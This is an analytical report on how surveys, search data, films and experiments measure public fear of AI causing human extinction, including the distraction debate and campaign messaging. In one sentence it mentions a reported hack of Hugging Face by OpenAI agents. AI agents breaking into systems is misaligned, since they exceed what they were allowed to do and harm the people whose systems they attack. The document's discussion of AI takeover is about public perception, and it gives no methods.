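Even then, a small change could be due to chance. If a second survey had the same 3.1-point margin of error as the Yahoo/YouGov one, the margin for the difference between them would be:

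√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points

The 53% would therefore have to rise above about 57% before chance became an unlikely explanation. A survey of this size could not reliably detect a three-point rise, even though such a rise would represent almost 8 million American adults.

The yearly surveys can't yet show how Coxon's warning affected public fear of AI. Chapman University and Pew both questioned people before he resigned, and Gallup's yearly figures can't show the warning's effect in a particular week. If Pew repeats its question in June 2027, the answers will also reflect nine months of other news.

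## What stories of runaway AI do to beliefs and to searches

A film about a murderous computer leads some people to ask Google whether it could really happen, and many more to look up showtimes, the cast or the ending. An analyst can easily mistake all of these searches for signs of fear. Films, series and press images also give people words for the danger, such as Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. They can make a machine takeover easier to picture than a biased algorithm that turns down a loan, but none of this necessarily makes people more afraid.

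### What newspapers and films portray

For their 2016 study, Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 onwards and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The number of such articles grew even faster because overall AI coverage rose sharply after 2009. These articles were still rare, with 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year.

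Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, 81% of the matches were correct. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were false matches. In the military check, requiring two votes removed the false matches but missed 41% of the real ones. A narrow list of search phrases similarly misses fearful searches.

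To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Worry about loss of control became more common there too. This suggests the worry was not limited to journalists, although Reddit users also read the news and are not typical of the public.

The study gives little sign that fiction drove the increase. The newspaper's "science fiction" keyword was most strongly associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, well before loss of control became a common worry. But mentions of AI in fiction grew over the 30 years, so fiction may have played some part.

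Films about AI may have moved from stories about threat and control towards more emotionally complex ones. *The Representation of Artificial Intelligence Characters in Cinema* (2026) found this shift across *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. But the four films were chosen deliberately, and the shift might have disappeared if a recent *Terminator* sequel had replaced *Her*, a love story.

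New films may also matter less than old ones. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* ranked the influence of AI films by how many Wikipedia pages link to them. Many of the most influential were science fiction from the 1970s and 1980s, such as *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. If people still picture AI as those films showed it, new films will have little effect on what they imagine.

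### The Terminator as shorthand

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the students expected to happen.

Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still mentioned it. One student had never seen *Terminator* but felt influenced by it. About a third used a science fiction title as shorthand for a whole scenario. For example, one student who was asked to describe a bad future answered, "Like the Matrix!"

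Students mostly described good futures briefly and vaguely, mentioning better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one explained that films show it more often because it offers more drama.

But few expected the bad future to happen the way the films show it. Most thought science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it heavily, and they typically placed its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A student could therefore describe a robot dictatorship in detail without worrying about one. The sample was small, young and educated, so the proportions may not apply to other people.

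This shorthand makes it hard to choose which search phrases to count. A person worried about losing control of AI may well type "could Skynet happen", which a list without film words would miss. But a list that includes "Skynet" also picks up searches by fans of the films, people checking trivia, and people interested in the British military satellites of the same name.

Students in the later interviews relied less on science fiction, because many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation and job losses. If the wider public has changed in the same way, searches for "Skynet" could fall while worry about AI rises.

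### Whether familiar stories are more frightening

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) helps to separate familiarity from fear. It surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about eight common stories of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. People said which stories they had heard, how concerned or excited each one made them, and how likely they thought it was to come true. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means 8 to 10 on a similar scale.

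| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising | Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | Strengthen military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
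| Alienation | Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People tended to think the stories they had heard were more likely to come true, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight stories. The correlation between having heard a story and being concerned about it is only 0.03, partly because people have less cause to worry about the hopeful stories. But among the fearful stories, Alienation concerned as many people as Obsolescence did, though far fewer had heard of it.

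This pattern is tentative because it rests on only eight stories, and it doesn't show that hearing a story makes people believe it. People may have heard more about job losses because job losses are more likely. Still, the pattern suggests that a story's fame is a poor guide to how much people fear it. Searches could be a poor guide too, since a famous story gives people more to look up.

The Uprising story was also milder than its name suggests. The description people saw included no rebellion or killing, so the 45% who were concerned were not necessarily afraid of anything like Skynet.

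When the survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is also the name of the technology. The Budapest students mentioned fiction far more often, probably because Vicsek and Pinter had asked them to imagine extreme futures. People seem more likely to mention films when they have to picture a disaster than when they have to say what AI is.

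### Experiments on science fiction and opinion

To find out whether fiction changes opinions, researchers have to vary people's exposure to it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did this in a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and news articles about them have used pictures of robots from the *Terminator* films.

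In the experiment, some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Half the sample said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half did this in the reverse order. Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction significantly affected opinion in the sample as a whole.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The study assigned the reminder at random but not the viewing habits, so something else about these viewers, such as an interest in technology or politics, could explain why they were more opposed.

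The overall result also doesn't rule out a small effect. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about six percentage points. The experiment also tested only a reminder lasting a few minutes. It can't show the effect of decades of films, because the people who got no reminder had grown up with the same films.

An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the "killer robots" label did not change support for a ban campaign. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had rather than creating it. But she thought the label did affect media coverage. If so, it could also increase searches for "killer robots" without changing opinions.

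Other surveys have found that science fiction viewers are more positive about technology. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a survey of 287 people by Riek, Adams and Robinson, found that those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes towards robots. Friendly films such as *Wall-E* seemed to contribute. In a University of Delaware survey, avid science fiction viewers were more likely than people who never watched it to favour developing AI, though 55% of the non-viewers also favoured it.

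These results don't necessarily contradict Young and Carpenter's, because someone can like robots and still not want to arm them. People who already like technology may also choose to watch more films about it, so the films may not have changed anyone's attitude.

Obozintsev tested written messages about AI instead of films. A message that combined a positive view of AI with a warning about opening Pandora's box made people feel more positive, but the messages had no other clear effect on emotions or opinions. When people described AI in their own words, however, they repeatedly mentioned killer robots and threatening computers. As in Budapest, people recalled these images easily, whether or not the images had changed their opinions.

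Personalised stories may have a larger effect. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to create "what if" stories about distant policy risks, tailored to individuals. The stories made the risks feel closer but changed policy attitudes less reliably. On satellite cybersecurity, they shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with an ordinary written scenario, enough to move an average person past about 70% of the comparison group. On science funding, the shift was only 0.16 standard deviations, and there was no significant effect compared with a placebo.

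One possible reason is that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years. If that is right, another story about runaway AI would probably change fewer minds in 2026 than before ChatGPT, because so many people have now heard about AI and formed a view.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a LessWrong post about a study of several AI-risk stories, reports that the most compelling was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. But a reader frightened by that story might search for "nerve agent" rather than "AI".

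### Searches about the film

Film studios have long known that people search for a film before they see it. Fox News (2015) reported on a Google study of 99 top-grossing films. Trailer searches four weeks before release could predict a film's opening takings with 94% accuracy, after Google accounted for the film's status and the time of year. Title searches two weeks before release were 92% accurate. Studios find these searches useful because they show who might buy a ticket, and there is no reason to think films about AI are different.

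Suppose people search for "rogue AI" 500 times in an ordinary week, and then a thriller called *Rogue AI* opens in June. In its opening week they search for it 10,000 times, mostly to find a cinema or read about the ending. If the busiest week is set to 100, an ordinary week scores 5. If a real incident in September doubled the ordinary searches to 1,000, the score would rise only to 10. The film would make it look as if people had panicked in June, and would make the real increase in worry in September look trivial.

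An analyst can remove some of these searches. Google Trends lets users exclude words with a minus sign, so an analyst studying "rogue AI" could leave out searches that also contain "film", "movie", "trailer" or "cast". This wouldn't remove searches for a film's title alone. Dates can also help. If searches rise in the month before a film opens, the film itself can't have frightened the searchers, though its trailer might have.

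*M3GAN*, a horror film about an AI doll that turns on people, shows how hard it is to isolate a film's effect. It opened on 6 January 2023, and TheWrap's *AI-Themed Movies Are on the Rise* called this perfect timing to benefit from growing anxiety about AI. But ChatGPT had come out five weeks earlier. According to Parrot Analytics' *Audiences are turning to classic films to understand the current AI craze* (2023), public awareness of ChatGPT grew rapidly at the start of that year, and searches for it peaked on 21 March. A jump in searches for "is AI dangerous" that January could have come from the film, the chatbot or both.

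Many people who looked up the film *M3GAN* probably did so for fun. Western Sydney University's *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* describes how the doll's dance became a meme and the doll herself became a gay icon. It argues that the film raises anxieties about technology and then defuses them through camp humour. A search for "M3GAN dance" is therefore poor evidence that the person searching fears AI.

Interest in AI can also increase demand for old films. TheWrap reported that audience demand for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills members of a spaceship's crew, rose 64.4% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, though comparing the film with old films unrelated to AI would make the case stronger. If ChatGPT was the cause, searches for "HAL 9000" could also rise because people are trying a chatbot.

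A better test would use a film that opens on different dates in different countries. The researcher would choose a phrase such as "is AI dangerous" in advance, then check whether searches for it rose first where the film opened first. News about AI usually reaches those countries at about the same time, so it couldn't easily explain why searches rose earlier in some than in others. Even then, only surveys before and after the release could show whether people were more afraid.

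### Whether the stories distort the danger

Some critics worry that fiction makes people afraid of the wrong things. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out, the World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) reported concerns that the film could make the public more worried about AI without helping them understand it. A BBC article asked whether the film would do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) similarly argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that media portrayals of AI help shape people's views of its threat, but they did not test this with a dataset.

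In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames the AI industry more than Hollywood for the extinction story. He argues that companies have imposed it on the public by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. In his view, the story flatters the people who build AI, because it implies that only a special genius could make something so dangerous. He also thinks journalists are poorly equipped to question it. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said on the programme that a 10% risk of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

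The newspaper record partly supports Ball. Fast and Horvitz note that coverage of AI began its steep rise in 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists on the technology's long-term effects. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting. People close to the industry were therefore helping to put these concerns in the news long before Jacob Coxon resigned.

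But this doesn't show that the story is false or that companies spread it to help themselves. Coxon accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which doesn't look like an attempt to promote them. A warning that benefits a company could still be correct. Ball says he objects to how the industry frames the debate and that the real argument is not about probabilities, so readers will need other evidence to judge how likely extinction is.

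Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious or have human-like motives, as a film villain does. The reviewers argue that such speculation draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested that claim in experiments with 10,800 people.

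The review makes a fair criticism of papers that rely on a machine becoming conscious and seeking revenge, but the criticism is weaker against the case for existential risk as a whole. The review left out books and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place, and its search for papers ended in September 2024. People also did not need to believe that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face hack were conscious to find the incident worrying.

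Vicsek and Pinter suggest that fiction may also lead people to dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like the plot of a film. A few of the students they interviewed had become more positive about AI in reaction to films they found too gloomy. Placing the danger 200 years away has a similar effect, because a danger that distant doesn't seem to require action now. The interviews show that some people think like this, but not how common it is.

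There is strong evidence that people borrow words and images from these stories, but only weak evidence that a brief reminder of them changes the average person's opinion. The effect of a lifetime of films is still unknown, because it is hard to find a comparison group of people who have never heard of the Terminator. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) noted that researchers knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research up to 2025, found that the effects were complex and depended heavily on context.

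Audience studies can't settle whether the stories exaggerate the danger, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk of losing control is tiny, a public that thinks of Skynet first has its priorities wrong. If Hinton is right that the risk is serious, the films may have misled people mainly by making a human victory look likely.

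## Testing claims about extinction warnings with search data

Since 2023, critics have argued that warnings about human extinction draw public attention away from the harms AI already causes. Some campaigners complain instead that the warnings don't move the public to act. People have used Google searches to test the first argument and to support the second. Both arguments are about cause and effect, so they are harder to support with search data than a claim that interest rose or fell.

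### The claim that warnings distract

In a June 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made a similar point in November, so the claim appealed to a technology company as well as to critics of the industry.

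Critics repeated the claim after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings also help AI companies, because a technology that could kill everyone sounds important enough to deserve huge investment.

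The usual argument that extinction warnings distract from other dangers of AI is that people have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But time spent reading about extinction could replace time spent on football rather than on algorithmic bias. A frightening story about one danger of AI could also lead people to read about others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction claim into two premises: that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and that those effects distract from present harms. It questions the first because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and the second because more investment wouldn't necessarily make people ignore AI's harms. But it accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract and explicitly played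 down present harms.

The claim also depends on whose attention it is about. Search data can show something about the public's attention, but very little about that of lawmakers, editors or the foundations that pay for research.

### The 2023 search analysis

In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance tested the claim using Google searches made since 1 January 2022. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to people focused on existential risk, looked at 14 subjects. Four were issues (algorithmic bias, AI ethics, copyright and autonomous weapons), and the others were five people and five organisations associated with AI ethics.

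The simplest test compared searches after the spring 2023 warnings with searches between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Interest rose in 11 of the 14 subjects, so attention to present harms probably did not collapse. But interest in AI was already growing, and interest in these subjects might have risen more without the warnings.

To allow for this, the researcher used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in present harms. In a simple linear form:

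interest in existential risk = a × general interest in AI + other causes

interest in a present harm = b × interest in existential risk + c × general interest in AI + other causes

The key number is b, which should be negative if extinction warnings distract people from other harms and positive if the warnings lead people to look up those harms.

When every series has the same scale, in standard deviations, b depends on three correlations:

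b = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ (1 − r₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between interest in existential risk and interest in the harm, r₂ is the correlation between interest in existential risk and general interest in AI, and r₃ is the correlation between interest in the harm and general interest in AI.

Suppose r₂ and r₃ are both 0.8, and r₁ is 0.7. Then b is (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17, so most of the strong correlation between the two subjects comes from general interest in AI. But if r₁ were 0.6, b would be about −0.11. Scores for rare queries contain plenty of error, and a modest error in one correlation can turn apparent help into apparent distraction.

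The table shows seven of the 14 results.

| Search subject | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Change after the spring 2023 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
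| Emily M. Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 (−0.24 to 0.13) | +0.3 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. An effect of −0.3 means that when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, interest in copyright falls by 0.3 standard deviations. That would move interest in copyright from its median to about the 38th percentile, while an effect of −0.1 would move interest in AI ethics only to about the 46th.

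The researcher concluded that interest in existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, except possibly for copyright. But the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero, so two of the four issues show a negative effect. AI ethics is arguably the more important exception, because copyright searches also cover songs, photographs and many other subjects unrelated to AI.

Four of the 14 intervals exclude zero; two are entirely positive and two entirely negative. If interest in existential risk had no effect on any subject, an average of 0.7 intervals would exclude zero by chance. So either some of the effects are real or the model leaves something out.

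### What the model could be missing

The estimates are right only if the "other causes" in the two equations are unrelated, and news coverage can easily make them related. When a reporter covers a warning about extinction and quotes Emily Bender as a critic, some readers look up the warning and others look up Bender. The article caused both searches, but the searches for Bender would be counted as an effect of interest in existential risk. This could explain why the estimate for Bender is the largest of the 14.

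Differences in timing could create false signs of distraction. Suppose extinction is in the news in May and a lawsuit over training AI on novels is in the news in September. Interest in copyright would then be high when interest in extinction was low. The model's estimate could be negative even if nobody had lost interest in copyright because of the news about extinction. This might explain why the estimates for copyright and AI ethics are negative although searches for both rose strongly after the warnings.

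Students are another possible hidden cause, because the school calendar could make both kinds of searches rise and fall together. Students look up "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" for essays during term and stop in the summer, and some of them write about existential risk too. The model also assumes that influence runs in one direction. If a scandal about biased software led people to wonder what else could go wrong with AI, the results would wrongly suggest that interest in existential risk had affected interest in AI ethics.

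As a check, the researcher estimated the warnings' effect on search interest in people known for warning about AI. The effects were positive for Stuart Russell (0.3), Max Tegmark (0.2), Nick Bostrom (0.1) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (0.1), but negative for Paul Christiano (−0.1). Most have the expected sign, which is mildly reassuring. But it is odd that the estimate for Yudkowsky, whose Time article was one of the warnings, is only a quarter of the estimate for Bender.

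The researcher acknowledged these problems, calling the search evidence weak and the causal model inaccurate. The analysis gives some reason to doubt that extinction warnings drew public attention away from present harms in 2023, but it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

### What an experiment adds

Researchers can avoid hidden common causes by running an experiment in which they randomly choose who sees a warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

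Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

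The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
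| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment raises the p-values because the researchers tested many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance), and some would look significant by chance. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, and its p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The fall did not appear in the larger third study. The one clearly significant result is a rise in concern about present harms, though the third study found only weak support for it.

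These results are much stronger evidence than the search analysis about whether reading about extinction makes people take present harms less seriously. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a news event or a school holiday can't explain a difference between the groups. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

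But the experiments measured people's opinions, while search data shows what they look up. A participant could rate bias and extinction as equally serious, then read only about extinction. The ratings didn't require anyone to choose between the two, as a reader with limited time must. Participants also saw only five headlines rather than months of coverage. They came from an online panel that the researchers balanced for ideology and gender, but they may still differ from the public in other ways.

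Hoes and Gilardi also report that people worry much more about present harms than about existential risks. People rated present harms as more likely, but rated the impact of both about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the study, objects that calling a danger less likely isn't the same as being less concerned about it. A commenter on the post added that stories about present harms could still distract people from the risk of extinction, even if the reverse isn't true.

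### Lawmakers and funders

The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy, and doesn't think either has happened. He says campaigners on both sides have benefited from each other's work.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but says they don't settle how the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

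Records of laws, meetings and grants are better evidence here than searches, and the evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as more speculative dangers. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

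Funding for work on AI ethics continued at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation, a major funder in the field, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in priorities that spring might not have affected grants until later.

### The claim that warnings don't mobilise people

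In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the second argument, that years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to produce a mass movement. This almost contradicts the first argument, since warnings that hardly interest people can't easily distract them. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants more public pressure for rules on AI. The team advises campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships instead, and hopes that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks.

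The paper suggests three psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth will advance a technology, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Part of the argument rests on three Google Trends charts of worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. The first shows that searches for "AI extinction" alone grew unevenly from a very low level, with a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The UK summit that November had little effect.

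The second chart adds searches for "AI suicide", which peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. The paper links these peaks to news about three people who died by suicide after using chatbots: a man in Belgium, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California. The third chart adds "AI regulation". Trippenbach and colleagues say that searches for regulation stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide became prominent in late August 2025. They conclude that the suicide stories raised interest in regulation, which years of extinction warnings had not done.

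### What the charts can support

Searches for "AI regulation" may look near zero only because they share a chart with "AI suicide", whose peak in August 2025 could have hidden a real rise two years earlier. US searches about AI regulation more than tripled between late May and late June 2025, according to the Cybernews and nexos.ai study. That study grouped several phrases and covered one country, so it doesn't directly contradict the charts, but it suggests that interest in regulation was rising before the August stories.

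The rise in August could have had other causes. New obligations under the European Union's AI Act began to apply that month, which gave companies a reason to look up the rules. The charts also cover the unexplained jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" that *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes. If suicide stories generally prompted searches about regulation, search interest in "AI regulation" should also have risen after the news about Setzer in October 2024. According to the paper, it stayed near zero until the following August, which counts against a general rule.

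Searches for "AI extinction" also had a smaller peak in August 2025, which the paper treats as a side effect of the suicide coverage. But it dates the peak to mid-August and the coverage to late August, so if both dates are right, the peak came before the coverage that supposedly caused it.

The choice of phrases matters as much as the scale. "AI suicide" is a natural search after hearing about a death, especially for someone who can't remember the victim's name. "AI extinction" is less natural, and someone who heard about the 2023 statement might instead have typed "will AI kill us", "AI apocalypse" or "Geoffrey Hinton". The charts would miss all of these searches. They also track only English phrases, even though they cover the whole world.

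Low search volume for "AI extinction" is therefore weak evidence that people are indifferent to extinction. Frequent searches for "AI suicide" are also weak evidence of a political movement, because a parent who reads about Adam Raine may check a child's phone rather than write to a senator. The paper describes its search data as illustrative and says that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict sustained action.

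### Surveys on belief and priority

The Seismic Foundation has better evidence from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). AI had low salience in the survey, even though many people were concerned about what it might do. People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

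The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found the same gap for extinction in particular (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). While 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

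That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for much of this small gap. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to how highly voters ranked it. The poll supports the Seismic Foundation's argument far better than the search charts do, because it measured both belief and priority in the same people.

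"Don't care" in the headline is an overstatement. Voters may care about AI but rank other problems higher, or they may leave extinction out because they can't see what any politician would do about it.

### Testing the messages directly

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

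This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, because many would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale. Each person answered 15 questions and saw a given message about three times on average, which gave the researchers nearly 16,000 sets of choices.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper describes existential risk as the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but it also reports that people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so messages about catastrophic dangers can still get people's attention.

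The scores only rank the messages against each other. If messages about jobs persuaded 12% of people to sign a petition and messages about extinction persuaded 10%, extinction would still rank lower. One theme would rank first even if none of the messages persuaded anyone. The test also measured only what people said would move them. Focus groups gave a reason to be cautious about jobs, the top-ranked theme, because people cared deeply about them but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

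Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better or worse message about extinction could have shifted the average for existential risk.

Disbelief probably doesn't explain why the extinction message scored low. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, which began two days after the test ended, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can apparently believe this and still find a message about jobs more motivating.

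### What September 2026 changes

Coxon's post reached a very large audience less than a year after the Seismic Foundation's paper came out. It is hard to argue after September 2026 that most people will turn away from a blunt warning about death. Lichtenberg reports that politicians also responded within about 48 hours, with a former UK Treasury minister calling for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposing a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

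Surveys from that month also found widespread worry. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years, so it can't be attributed to Coxon. But it weakens the paper's 2025 statement that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks, at least among liberals.

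None of this shows that the warning mobilised people, because the evidence consists of views, survey answers and statements by politicians rather than petitions, donations or votes. The campaign against data centres is a clearer example of mobilisation. Lichtenberg cites a count by the group Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Many of those opponents were worried about electricity bills, the kind of concrete, personal concern that the Seismic Foundation recommends.

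Coxon chose the theme that did worst in the paper's test. His success would still fit the paper's claim that people see AI as part of a wider set of grievances if anger about data centres made people more willing to listen to him.

The Seismic Foundation recommends tracking donations to campaign groups and their membership, which would show whether the people who saw Coxon's post did anything about it. Pollsters could also repeat The Argument's questions from June. If the warning raised the political importance of extinction, voters who expect extinction should now be much more likely than other voters to put AI among their top two issues.

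## When search figures change for reasons other than public interest

Search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for 58 days, and returned to its earlier path of steady growth on 2 August. Public interest rarely starts and stops so abruptly. Computer programs, a change at Google or a fault in the data could also have caused the increase. On a monthly chart, which would hide the sudden start and end, the increase would look like a summer of public worry about AI.

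### The jump of June 2025

The dates fit poorly with a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that a European Commission consultation caused the rise in searches. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after searches rose, and lasted six weeks, but searches stayed high for another two weeks. They fell on 2 August, the day the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply, although the new rules should have led more people to look up AI risk.

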